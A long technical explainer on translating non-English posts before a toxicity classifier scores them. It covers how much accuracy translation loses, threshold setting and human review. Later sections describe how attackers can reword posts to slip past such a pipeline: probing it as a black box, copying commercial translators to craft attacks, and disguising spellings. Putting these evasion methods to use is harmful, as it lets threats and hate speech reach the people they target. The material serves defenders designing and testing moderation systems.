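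Suppose a toxicity classifier is 90% accurate on original comments and 83% accurate on round-trip comments, while a classifier trained and tested on round-trip comments is 86% accurate. Per translation step, lost information lowers accuracy by an estimated (90 − 86) / 2 = 2 points and distribution shift lowers it by (86 − 83) / 2 = 1.5 points, for a total of 3.5 points. Training on translated text would recover at most the 1.5 points lost to distribution shift.

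Some of the lost information may have little value. For example, a classifier may rely on a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with the right label. If translation removes that pattern, the first formula still counts this as a loss.

### Which tasks and languages lose most

The researchers applied the formulas to six tasks and 15 languages. Five of the languages were high-resource and related to English (such as German and Spanish), five were high-resource but unrelated (such as Turkish and Japanese), and five were low-resource and unrelated (such as Oromo and Uyghur). Translation reduced accuracy more for the unrelated and low-resource languages. Most of the loss came from information lost in translation, but a significant part came from distribution shift.

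Results varied greatly by task. Losses were largest on multiple-choice science questions, which are full of technical terms and whose answer options are often too short to translate properly on their own. Losses were small on XStoryCloze, whose stories are five short, simple sentences. Distribution shift was largest on XNLI, the inference task where adapting the translator and training data had helped most. Social media posts are often short and lack context, so they may be more like the science answers than the stories, but none of the six tasks tested this.

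Multilingual models also do worse in low-resource languages, so a large translation loss in Oromo, for instance, is not in itself a reason to classify Oromo text directly. All the estimates come from a single training run per setting, so small differences between languages aren't reliable.

### Do both directions cost the same?

Dividing by two assumes that translating out of English loses as much information as translating into it. Artetxe and colleagues present this as an assumption, and there is reason to doubt it. Translation models are usually trained on far more English than Nepali, so they may do better when writing English. In the example, the step into English would lower accuracy by 1 point instead of 2 if it caused a quarter of the information loss, and by 3 points if it caused three quarters.

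A more basic problem is that a round trip starting in English can only lose distinctions that English makes. The contempt in "kisama" was never in the English text, so the formula cannot measure its loss. The method also starts from text that is probably cleaner than social media posts. Both problems make the estimated loss too low for native posts, whereas a weak translator out of English makes it too high.

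A direct test has to start with text in the other language. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) built a Spanish version of the inference task with 2,490 examples written by native speakers, then had it translated into English by professionals and by machine. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RoBERTa has no score on the Spanish text because it is English-only.

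| Model and training data | Native Spanish | Human translation into English | Machine translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, original English | 81.0 | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| XLM-R, English round trip through Spanish | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| RoBERTa, original English | – | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| RoBERTa, English round trip through Spanish | – | 80.3 | 80.5 |

A single machine translation into English lowered XLM-R's accuracy by 2.5 points, from 81.0% to 78.5%. Training on round-trip text recovered 0.9 points, which can be attributed to distribution shift, leaving 1.6 points attributed to lost information. The true loss may be larger, because XLM-R had been trained on English examples and so should have had an advantage on the English translations. If translation lowers accuracy equally in both directions, a round trip from English through Spanish should lower it by about 5 points on comparable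 examples. Measuring the round-trip loss with the same translator would test that assumption.

Mischinger and colleagues' experiment with forum posts, described earlier, is another single-step test, and it found almost no loss.

### Why a translated benchmark can mislead

Many multilingual test sets, like X-Guard's, are translated from English, so translate-test gives the classifier text that has been translated twice instead of once.

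The double translation creates its own patterns. In XNLI, professional translators translated the two sentences of each pair separately. For the pair "The firm purchased a factory" and "The firm purchased a building", one translator might choose the equivalent of "bought" and the other the equivalent of "acquired". The translated sentences would then share fewer words, and classifiers for this task rely heavily on shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other.

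Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre found that this affected earlier results. Training RoBERTa on round-trip text instead of original English raised its average translate-test accuracy on XNLI from 77.7% to as much as 82.3%. The same kind of training had no clear benefit on test sets that had not been translated. For Spanish, the gain was 2.8 points on XNLI but only 1.5 on the machine-translated version of the native examples. The comparison is imperfect because the translators were different, but it suggests that the distribution shift is larger on XNLI than it would be for a pipeline run on native text.

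A translated benchmark can also understate the loss. Its insults, people and topics come from English writing, so they were all originally expressed in English and should be easier to translate back into English than Nepali slang. The benchmark may overstate or understate the loss overall, depending on which effect is stronger.

### Bad translations in safety benchmarks

Safety tests for chatbots have a similar problem. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to harmful prompts in ten languages. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the question:

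P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is a model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The term β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The factor α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

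Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but most of the translations were good, and a few bad ones could hardly produce a strong correlation. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%, even though the benchmark's translations were supposed to be native quality. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, where about two would be expected by chance. One changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", so a model's answer to it doesn't show how the model responds to requests for help with car theft.

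Some perfectly translated prompts also had extreme gaps. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a racial slur specific to the United States.

The failure rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok. A builder therefore needs to know the English error rate before attributing errors in other languages to translation. These results come from chatbots that answer prompts, and a classifier that screens posts may behave differently.

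### Building a native test set

The decision procedure calls for a test set of real posts, which should cover more than one kind of writing. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre took their Spanish premises from five websites, including a newspaper, an economics forum and a celebrity magazine. A platform should likewise sample posts from different communities and dialects. At least part of the sample should be random, because a sample of only the posts that the existing classifier flagged would leave out the ones it misses.

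Once native speakers have labelled the source texts, the builder can have them translated into English twice, by professional translators and by the pipeline's own translator, and keep the original labels for both versions. If the classifier does well on the human version and badly on the machine version, a better translator should help. In the Spanish experiment, the classifier scored slightly higher on the machine version, so professional translation would not have improved the result.

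It also helps to have people label the English translations without seeing the originals or their labels. If they miss an insult that native speakers flagged in the original, the translation has probably lost it, although people sometimes disagree even when they read the same text.

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls for culturally grounded benchmarks that go beyond translated English prompts. It also warns that current methods can suppress harmless dialect, mixed-language writing and expressions of identity. The test set should include enough harmless posts of these kinds to measure their false-positive rate separately.

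For some languages, a builder can start with existing data. The ten public collections used in *Translate, then Detect* contain between 500 texts (Hebrew) and 21,000 (Portuguese) per language. Their definitions of toxicity differ, so someone should relabel a sample under the platform's own rules.

The number of posts needed depends on how often translation changes whether the classifier is right. When the same posts are tested in two versions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is roughly 1.96 × √(d / n), where n is the number of posts and d is the share that the classifier gets right in one version but wrong in the other. If d is 8%, 300 posts give a margin of about ±3.2 points, which is too wide to detect a loss of 2 points. About 770 posts would narrow the margin to ±2 points.

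## Reducing the loss

A builder who has measured the loss on native posts can try to reduce it by changing the translator, the amount of text it translates at once, the classifier's training data or the decision threshold. Some loss will remain, so the pipeline also needs a rule for passing doubtful posts to a person.

### Choosing the translator

On XNLI, switching from the supplied translations to NLLB's gained translate-test 3.1 points and translate-train only 0.2, because in translate-test an error falls on the very post that the classifier has to label. (One sentence in the paper by Artetxe and colleagues swaps the two gains, but its results tables are clear.)

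Scattered translation errors do little damage in translate-train, but a consistent error would do more. If the translator always turned the slang for a drug dealer into "camel", for example, the classifier's training data would contain no correct translation of the term.

The difference is larger in low-resource languages. *To Translate or Not to Translate* (Ebing and Glavaš, 2023) compared NLLB with Google Translate on an inference task in Aymara, Guarani and Quechua, where random guessing scores about 33%. Switching to Google Translate raised translate-test accuracy from 53.1% to 63.6%, but translate-train accuracy only from 62.9% to 63.1%. On sentiment in Javanese and Sundanese, the switch improved translate-test by less than a point. General rankings of translators are therefore a weak guide, and it's worth testing at least two on the actual task.

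If no translator supports the language, translate-test is a poor choice. Ebing and Glavaš set NLLB's source language to the most similar one it supported. Accuracy on the inference task was about 37%, compared with 44% for zero-shot transfer. Translating the training data into that related language gave 47.5%.

### Translating whole posts

NLLB needs adapting before it can translate whole documents reliably. Artetxe and colleagues adapted it without human translations by fine-tuning it on documents made from the classifier's own training data. They translated the English examples into the target languages sentence by sentence and joined the translated sentences, with a marker between separate parts such as the two statements in an XNLI pair. They then trained NLLB to turn each joined text back into the original English.

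With the adapted translator, XNLI accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.8%. Fine-tuning on the same material split into single sentences raised it to only 80.8%, so most of the gain came from translating the parts together. A translator given both statements can translate a repeated foreign word the same way each time and use one sentence to resolve a pronoun in the next. Fine-tuning on original English as the target text probably also brought the translations closer to the style the classifier had learned. The gain was smaller on product reviews (57.6% to 58.3%), and accuracy on school exams did not improve.

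Comments often make sense only as replies, so a platform could translate each comment together with the one it answers and mark the boundary between them. The experiments did not include comment threads, so the platform would have to test this itself. A language model can usually translate a whole post without special training. In *Translate, then Detect*, the language models received each comment in a single request.

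### Training on round-trip translations

The other way to reduce distribution shift is to change the classifier's training data. The builder adds round-trip translations of the English training examples to the original data, with the same labels. The classifier then learns to recognise an insult or a complaint in machine-translated English as well as in ordinary English.

This raised XNLI accuracy from 79.9% to 85.2% in experiments by Artetxe and colleagues. XNLI's test set is itself translated, which may have inflated the gain. Accuracy also rose on MARC, whose reviews were originally written in each language, but only from 57.6% to 58.8%. That smaller gain is the better guide to what a platform with native posts can expect from a simple task.

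Combining round-trip training with a better source of translations gave different results in the two papers. The table shows accuracy in per cent with RoBERTa as the classifier.

| Better translation from | Neither change | Better translation only | Round-trip training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting NLLB to documents (XNLI) | 79.9 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| Replacing NLLB with Google Translate (Aymara, Guarani, Quechua) | 53.1 | 63.6 | 62.4 | 69.9 |

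Combining the two methods gained 6.0 points on XNLI, less than the 9.2-point sum of their separate gains (3.9 and 5.3). Artetxe and colleagues explain that both methods address the same mismatch between the translations and the classifier's training data, so once one has removed most of it, adding the other helps little.

In the three American languages, the combination gained 16.8 points out of a possible 19.8. Google Translate probably preserved information that NLLB lost, so a builder whose classifier loses accuracy mainly because translation drops information should look for a better translator first. However, the test set in these languages was itself translated, so the gains on native text could be smaller.

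How the training data is translated also matters. Artetxe and colleagues used random sampling to translate XNLI and the reviews out of English because it gave more varied training examples. Ebing and Glavaš, however, found that beam search did better for translate-train in low-resource languages, scoring 62.6% on the inference task against 56.2% for sampling. For translating back into English, beam search makes sense if the live pipeline uses it, since the training data should resemble what the classifier will receive.

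It is less clear how much round-trip training helps when a language model does the translating. None of the classifiers in *Translate, then Detect* were trained on translated text, and the paper suggests that such training might improve its results further. The mismatch between the training text and the translated text probably still exists, because language models' translations also contain translationese.

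The evidence on language models as classifiers of translated text is mixed. *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people. In three comparisons, its F-score was 0.04 to 0.06 lower on translations than on originals, and fine-tuning on translated text then raised it by 0.08 to 0.21. Fine-tuning also taught the model the task, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to translated English. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5, label attitudes to language in Luxembourgish news comments. Even without fine-tuning, the model did best on English versions from Google Translate. The researchers had corrected mistranslated names of countries and languages by hand, which a live pipeline could not do.

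### Setting a threshold for each language

A threshold chosen on English messages may be wrong for translated ones. Suppose an operator receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. On English messages, its threshold gives a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On translated messages, the same threshold gives a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The table shows these results and three attempts to improve them by moving the threshold.

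| Messages and threshold | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original threshold | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Translated, same threshold | 750 | 2,970 | 20% |
| Translated, raised to match English false alarms | about 690 | 1,980 | 26% |
| Translated, raised to match English precision | about 640 | about 1,400 | 31% |
| Translated, lowered to match English recall | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |

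The last three rows assume that the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the AUC falls only from 0.99 to 0.96, but catching the same 900 messages produces about five times as many false alarms.

Changing the threshold cannot restore the English result, because translation has made some harmful messages score lower than harmless ones. If translation had shifted the scores without changing the ranking, recall and the false-positive rate would have moved in the same direction. Recall fell while the false-positive rate rose, so the ranking must have got worse.

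If translation had lowered every score by the same amount, a recall of 75% would have come with a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, and lowering the threshold would have completely restored the English result. A builder should check whether this simple fix works before retraining anything.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that choose among fixed options and report how confident they are. For each model, they picked the confidence threshold at which 95% of its accepted answers in English were correct. At the same threshold, an average of 92.6% of accepted answers were correct in 13 other languages, and 90.0% in Tamil, because the models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

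Setting a new threshold for each language with 50 labelled items brought average accuracy to 93.7%, and 200 items brought it to 94.7%. However, the new thresholds accepted fewer of the models' answers. Getting back to 95% accuracy meant accepting only 73% of answers on average and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. The models' confidence scores also became less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a new threshold cannot correct. These models read the foreign text directly, so the figures for translate-test could differ.

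*KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) describes a detector of persuasion techniques that combined a multilingual model with a RoBERTa model that read translations. The best single threshold across languages was 0.29, but the best for English was 0.225, and performance in French dropped sharply above 0.3.

A threshold should be set using posts originally written in the foreign language. Du and colleagues tested their models on two translations of the same XNLI items, and the models got 87.1% right when a language model had done the translation and 81.2% when people had. A threshold set on English posts machine-translated into the foreign language could therefore look safer than it is.

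Two hundred labels may also be too few when harmful posts are rare. Estimating a recall of 75% to within 5 points takes about 290 harmful posts. If one post in a hundred is harmful, a random sample would need about 29,000 posts to contain that many. Evaluators can get by with fewer labels by sampling a larger share of the high-scoring posts than of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full stream. They still need a decent sample of the low-scoring posts, because these include the harmful posts the classifier missed.

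### When to leave the decision to a person

Operators can try to spot bad translations with a quality-estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is from the source text and the translation itself, without a human reference translation. They could then send posts whose translations score low to a better translator or to a moderator.

Reasonable evidence supports sending poorly translated texts to a better translator. In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) translated every text with a model of 7 billion parameters, scored the translations, and sent the texts with the worst scores to a model of 70 billion. Human judges rated the combined output about as highly as the large model's, although the large model handled only 30% to 50% of the texts. Using the small model's own confidence to pick the texts worked hardly better than picking at random.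 The human ratings covered only English into Spanish and Japanese, so they don't show how well the method works for translating Nepali comments into English.

Using the score to decide whether to trust the classifier is riskier. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) tested whether quality scores predict an English model's failures on machine-translated text. The model had handled every test item correctly in English, and it then received machine translations of the foreign-language versions. For scores that need no reference translation, the correlation was between 0.03 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect.

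An example from the study shows why. A Chinese speaker asks whether Cambridge has good Jamaican food, and the translation asks whether Cambridge has "a good meal in Jamaica". Most of the words are right, but a restaurant search would look in the wrong country. The same problem arises when a translated post loses only its insult. The study tested database queries, question answering and tracking requests in a dialogue. Newer quality models may also do better, so builders should repeat the check on their own posts.

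Low translation-quality scores seem to identify groups of texts with more errors. In *No One Fits All* (2026), a study of when language models should translate exam questions before answering, accuracy was lower among the 30% of questions with the worst translations. The selector trained to choose between translating and answering directly still often chose translation for these questions. Bad translations tend to come from languages the model also reads poorly, which may be why answering directly was not clearly better.

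Choosing the cut-off for a bad translation is also difficult. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, set it at 70% on its quality scale after native speakers had checked 20 translations in each of four languages, then applied it to the rest. The paper acknowledges that one cut-off may not suit every language. Farinhas and colleagues avoided a fixed cut-off by ranking the translations in each batch and sending on the lowest-ranked share. A platform that handles comments one at a time could do something similar by basing each language's cut-off on the previous week's scores.

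The earlier example shows how to judge whether quality estimation is worth using for abstention. The translated pipeline missed 250 harmful messages. If the operator can pay for 5,000 more human reviews, lowering the threshold would find about 125 of the missed messages, under the same bell-curve assumption. Reviewing 5,000 unflagged messages at random would find about 13. Reviewing the 5,000 unflagged messages with the lowest estimated translation quality is a better use of the money only if it finds more than 125. A builder can estimate how many it would find by labelling a few hundred of those messages.

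Some posts should go to a human reviewer whatever their scores, including those in unsupported languages and those the translator refused to translate. Refusals can be hard to count automatically. In *Translate, then Detect*, annotators checked a sample of the Levantine Arabic outputs that the detector had flagged as refusals and found that only 40% were.

### What the repairs cost

Round-trip training adds no work when handling a post, but preparing the data can take many translations. XNLI has about 393,000 training examples and 14 languages besides English, so translating every example into each language and back takes about 11 million translations. A toxicity dataset of 30,000 comments with one target language needs only 60,000.

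A larger translator costs more on every post. Farinhas and colleagues estimate computing cost as proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens generated. If a small translator handles every post and a large one handles a share η of them again, the cost compared with using the large one for everything is

relative cost = (S + Q) / L + η

where S, Q and L are the sizes of the small translator, the quality model and the large translator. With their sizes of 7, 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, sending on 30% of posts costs about 41% as much, and sending on 50% costs about 61%. The posts sent on also wait for two translations and a quality check, which matters if the platform screens comments before they appear.

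Translating each post several times can also improve accuracy. Ebing and Glavaš translated test items into English, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, classified each version with its own model and averaged the results. This added about two points on the inference and sentiment tasks compared with round-trip training alone, but it requires four translations and four classifiers per post.

Labelling 200 posts is cheap for one language, but 20 languages need 4,000 labels from people who read those languages, and rare harms require many more. A new translator can also change the scores, so the builder has to recheck the thresholds after every switch and may need to redo the round-trip training data.

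## What an attacker who writes the source text can do and know

The error rates so far are for text by writers who were not thinking about the translator. A writer who wants the pipeline to fail can reword a post until one version gets through. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of passing, twenty rewordings would give an 88% chance that at least one passed. Real rewordings are not independent, so the actual chance may differ, but a pipeline that is accurate on average can still fail on the version the writer settles on.

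### Where the error can occur

Write the pipeline as F(T(x)), where x is the source text, T is the translator and F is the classifier. The attacker controls only x. Starting from a text that the pipeline labels correctly, the attacker looks for an altered text x′ such that

F(T(x′)) ≠ F(T(x)), and x′ still means the same as x to readers of the source language.

Researchers call such an x′ an adversarial example. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) use the same notation in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* and distinguish attacks on the translator, on the classifier and on both.

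An attacker could reword the comment that scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.7 so that the translator drops the insult, and the classifier then correctly gives the harmless English text a low score. Or the translation may be faithful but use an English phrase that the classifier has not learned to recognise as abuse. Small errors in both models can also combine. If the translator softens the insult, the score might fall to 0.75, and if the classifier slightly underrates the resulting phrase, the score might fall to 0.68. The comment would then pass, even though testing each model separately would probably not reveal either error.

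The formula leaves out the language detector, though a writer can cause errors there too. Participants in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in low-resource languages, said that existing systems detect languages poorly. The detector can count as part of T because its errors reach the classifier through the translation.

Researchers start from a given sentence and limit how far the attack may change it, but someone spreading a threat can write a new sentence or use a code word that the intended readers know. Laboratory success rates may therefore understate the danger. They can also overstate it, because researchers rely on automatic similarity scores, and a rewording that changes the meaning can still score as similar.

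### Getting harmful text passed

An attacker with this aim harms the people the text threatens or deceives, who usually read the attacker's language. Such text often goes undetected even without an attack. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) reports that Swahili hate speech goes undetected, and that a false claim that Ethiopian troops had seized an Eritrean port spread widely on Facebook before fact-checkers debunked it.

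Some people choose their language to avoid moderation. Taylor (2022), in *Fortune*, describes users of the Chinese platform Weibo who wrote in Cantonese to get criticism of lockdowns past the censors. For CDT's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), a digital-rights group interviewed users, moderators and company staff. Some Quechua speakers said they posted in Quechua when they expected a platform to moderate the same words in Spanish. A company representative said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, so a few of these posts may have gone through a pipeline like the one described here.

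Other users in that study disguised words. Tamil speakers inserted asterisks or spaces, and Arabic speakers in the Maghreb replaced letters with numbers or left out the dots that distinguish Arabic letters. They were often trying to protect political speech that they believed platforms were suppressing unfairly. The same techniques can hide a threat or protect legitimate speech, so a defender who blocks every unusual spelling will harm these users.

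There is no known documented case of a writer evading moderation by choosing words for how a machine would translate them. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because platforms rarely explain how a particular post got through and a writer who succeeds has no reason to report it. The known attacks on machine translators come from research. For example, AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an attack on Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran that researchers at Berkeley demonstrated.

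### Getting harmless text flagged

Here the victim is the person who wrote the harmless text, who may lose a post or an account. The result can be much worse, as in the 2017 arrest over a mistranslated "good morning" post, though that error was apparently accidental.

An attacker seldom controls what another person writes, but can circulate a slogan or caption that translates badly and wait for others to copy it, or find a harmless post that already translates badly and report it. CDT found that users in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili communities organised mass reporting, in which many people report the same post or account until the platform removes it. Some people use mass reporting to silence others, and some use it to get abuse taken down. The study does not connect mass reporting with mistranslation, and there is no known documented case of anyone deliberately using mistranslation against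 another person.

In experiments, harmless input has produced offensive output. Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023), in *Translate your gibberish*, searched for strings of Russian letters that form no word but translate into fluent English. They found such strings for Google, DeepL and Yandex, and some of the translations were vulgar. A Russian reader would see only nonsense, so these strings can't carry a hidden message, but a classifier might flag a post containing one as abusive. The findings may not last long, because the researchers got their main Google results through an old browser, which loaded an earlier version of the translator, and could not fully reproduce them in current browsers.

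### Misleading a reviewer who reads only the translation

Sending doubtful posts to a person helps only if that person can see what the translator lost. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (Lien and Vishwanath, 2025) describes a leaked document from 2022 that said Facebook gave English-speaking reviewers Google translations of borderline posts. In CDT's Tamil case study, moderators had to judge machine translations without being told the original language. A reviewer in that position could harm readers by letting a threat through, or harm an author by removing a harmless post.

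The leaked document includes a Mandarin post that Lien and Vishwanath translate as "You go die". The reviewers' version was "Monkey". The characters appear to spell the threat by sound, and the first one means "monkey". The writer may have been trying to avoid moderation, but such spelling is also common in jokes, and the document does not show what the writer intended.

Lien and Vishwanath then asked people whether four of the posts broke a platform's rules. They analysed answers from 88 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, who read the originals, and 175 people in an English-language survey, who read Facebook's translations. Mandarin speakers were more likely than English speakers to object to three of the posts, including the threat, and less likely to object to the fourth, which Facebook had translated as "Die loyal fans". The difference was statistically significant for three of the four posts.

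The survey does not show how much of the difference came from translation. Nobody read an accurate English version, so the two groups may also have disagreed because they had different ideas about what is offensive. The respondents were not trained moderators, and the researchers excluded 36% of the English sample but only 12% of the Mandarin sample for objecting to too many harmless control posts. Even without the survey, it is clear that an English-speaking reviewer who saw only "Monkey" could not have known that the post was a threat that said "You go die".

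As with the other two aims, no documented case has come to light of someone deliberately writing for the reviewer's translation.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker's chances of success depend heavily on how much of the pipeline they can see. With white-box access, the attacker sees the models' internals and can calculate which change to a text would alter the output most. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the results. The pipeline contains two models, the translator and the classifier, and an attacker may have access to one but not the other.

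| Access | What the attacker can observe | When this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, whole pipeline | The internals of both models | The operator uses open models without changing them |
| Black-box, with scores | The final score for any text | A company sells moderation as a service and returns scores |
| Black-box, labels only | Whether a post passes | The attacker posts on the platform and waits |
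| Translator only | The translation of any text | The operator uses a public translation service |
| Neither model | Only the output of other translators | Both models are private |

Testing posts on the live platform is slow, and the results are hard to interpret. A post may stay up because it passed the classifier or because the platform has not checked it yet. The attacker may also lose an account after repeated violations.

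A public translator avoids these problems. If Facebook's reviewers read Google translations, anybody could check before posting roughly what a reviewer would see. A bilingual writer needs no other software to try several wordings and keep one whose English version looks harmless. An operator who uses an open model such as NLLB gives the attacker white-box access to the translator, even if the classifier is secret.

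An attacker who wants to automate the search can substitute another classifier for the hidden one. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used one classifier to guide their attacks on the translation's label and a different one to measure success. But they had trained both on translations of the same dataset. A real attacker would not have the platform's labelled posts, so the substitute would probably be a less reliable guide.

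The searches do not need many translation requests. Chertkov and colleagues allowed 1,000 per service. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) found that an existing black-box method needed about 300 translations to attack one sentence. Request limits may therefore do little to stop a patient attacker.

### Copying a commercial translator

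An attacker with only black-box access to a translator can try to build a copy and examine that instead. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, did this with Google, Bing and Systran. They sent the services ordinary sentences, collected the translations, and trained their own models to reproduce them. For English to German they used about 4.5 million sentences and estimated that collecting the data could cost as little as $10.

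Each English-to-German copy scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the service it imitated. The researchers also copied Google's Nepali-to-English translator, using about 100,000 sentences from Nepali Wikipedia and two million from other websites. Google's service scored 22.1 BLEU and the copy 22.0. The translator in the example pipeline would therefore not have been hard to copy, even though Nepali is a low-resource language.

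The researchers had white-box access to their own copies, so they could calculate which words to replace. They then tried the successful inputs on the real services. They measured two attacks on English-to-German translation, using the same 200 news sentences for both. "Word flip" changes the input so that a chosen word in the translation becomes its opposite. "Nonsense" garbles the input but leaves the translation the same. The last column multiplies the two success rates to give each attack's success rate across all 200 sentences.

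| Attack and service | Worked on the copy | Of those, also worked on the service | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word flip, Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Word flip, Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Word flip, Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Nonsense, Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Nonsense, Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Nonsense, Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

When the researchers searched for attacks on an ordinary translation model instead of one trained to imitate Google, only 8.8% of the successful attacks also worked on Google, about half the rate for the imitation model. Wallace and colleagues also showed that appending a phrase could make a service omit text.

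One proposed defence is for the service to sometimes return a different but still accurate translation, chosen to mislead anyone training a copy. In a simulation, this reduced the share of nonsense attacks that transferred from the copy to the service, from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%. The translations became slightly worse, and the service had to generate 100 candidates for each one.

The study is mainly of historical interest, because the researchers tested the services as they were in April 2020 and reported the weaknesses to all three companies. The researchers also copied the Nepali translator but did not attack it.

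### Whether attacks carry over between translators

Merkhofer and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker has no copy and must practise on a different translator. They used eight systems translating 1,418 English news sentences into German, Czech or Chinese. They built rewordings from a large collection of paraphrases and set a stricter test of success than Wallace and colleagues:

S = 1 + d_target − d_source

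Here d_target is the proportion by which the attack lowers the translation's quality score, and d_source is the loss of similarity between the altered source text and the original. An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1, meaning it damaged the translation more than it changed the source. For example, if a rewording reduces similarity by 7%, the translation score must fall by more than 7%. The researchers adjusted the scores so that a given loss meant about the same in each language.

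Attacks succeeded against all eight systems when the attacker could query the system under attack, but they seldom succeeded when the attacker had practised on a different system. Of the 56 possible pairings of a practice system with a target, attacks succeeded in only 2 on average. The number rose to 16 when the attacker also had professional translations to aim against, but a real attacker would rarely have those.

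The figure of 2 in 56 understates the attacker's chances because it counts averages over the whole test set. Among individual sentences, 35% of the transferred attacks met the criterion, even without professional translations. An attacker who wants to get one post through does not need a favourable average, but may not know which wording will work.

Practising on several translators also helped. The researchers attacked each of eight systems in turn, using rewordings chosen with the other seven. They succeeded against four systems without using professional translations and against seven when they used them. An attacker who can't see the operator's translator would therefore do better to look for wordings that several public translators get wrong.

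The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Their percentages aren't comparable, because Wallace and colleagues counted changes to particular words, whereas Merkhofer and colleagues compared the damage to a whole translation with the change to the source. Wallace and colleagues also practised their attacks on deliberate copies of the target system. When they used an ordinary model instead, the attacks carried over less often, which is consistent with the later study.

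Neither study measured how often an attack changes a classifier's label, which is what a moderation platform most needs to know. Both attacked translation out of English by dedicated translation systems rather than large language models. Their transfer rates are therefore a poor basis for estimating the risk to a current pipeline that translates posts into English.

### How translation removes attacks

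Translation can also undo an attack. Many attacks on classifiers replace a word with an unusual synonym or misspell it. A translator may turn the odd wording back into ordinary language, and the classifier then labels the text correctly.

Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost in Translation: Generating Adversarial Examples Robust to Round-Trip Translation*, tested six attacks on an English model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They translated the altered reviews into Spanish, German and French and back to English. On average, just over 66% of the successful attacks stopped working after a round trip through at least one of the three languages.

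That figure assumes the defender can try three languages, so a defender who picked one in advance would stop fewer attacks. The paper gives single-language results for one of the six methods, TextFooler, and about 51% of its attacks survived each language. TextFooler was the least robust of the six, so attacks from the other methods would presumably survive more often.

Bhandari and Chen then added translation to the search for attacks. Their program translated each candidate rewording into the chosen languages and back, and kept it only if the classifier still got the result wrong. This condition made attacks harder to find, and the program succeeded on 60% to 75% as many reviews as the original methods did. Between 67% and 74% of its attacks still fooled the classifier after a round trip through a language that the search had not used, compared with about 51% for ordinary TextFooler.

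The 66% is a poor estimate of how much protection translate-test gives, because the experiment used a round trip. In the notation above, it tested F(T₂(T₁(x))), where x is an English text, T₁ translates it out of English and T₂ translates it back. The attacker had chosen English words to fool an English classifier, and either translation could replace them. Translate-test has only one translation, and the classifier never sees the attacker's own words.

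Translation makes some attacks harder. A Nepali writer can't directly insert an English synonym that confuses the classifier, but has to find Nepali wording that the translator will translate into that synonym. Attacks built to fool a Nepali classifier may also fail, because the pipeline uses a different classifier and the translator may remove the alteration. But a writer who tests each wording on the pipeline's own translator, as Bhandari and Chen's program did, has already accounted for its effect and only needs the wording to still work after one translation.

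## Rewordings that change the label of the translation

A rewording can ruin a translation without changing its label. A negative review may come out ungrammatical and still read as a complaint, so a drop in translation quality is a poor measure of the danger to a classifier. Sadrizadeh and colleagues built an attack called ACT ("Altering Class of Translation") that aims to change the label. They released the study in 2023 and published it in 2024.

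ACT works on one sentence at a time. It removes each word in turn to see which ones matter most to the translation and its label, then replaces those words with similar ones. It sends each new version through the translator and a classifier, and drops versions that fail automatic checks, such as those for grammar or similarity to the original. The attacker needs only black-box access to both models, including the classifier's scores.

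### A fooled translator and a fooled classifier

The search ends when a new version meets two conditions:

Difference: sim(y, y′) < t

Margin: max(w′ᵢ for i ≠ z) − w′_z > m

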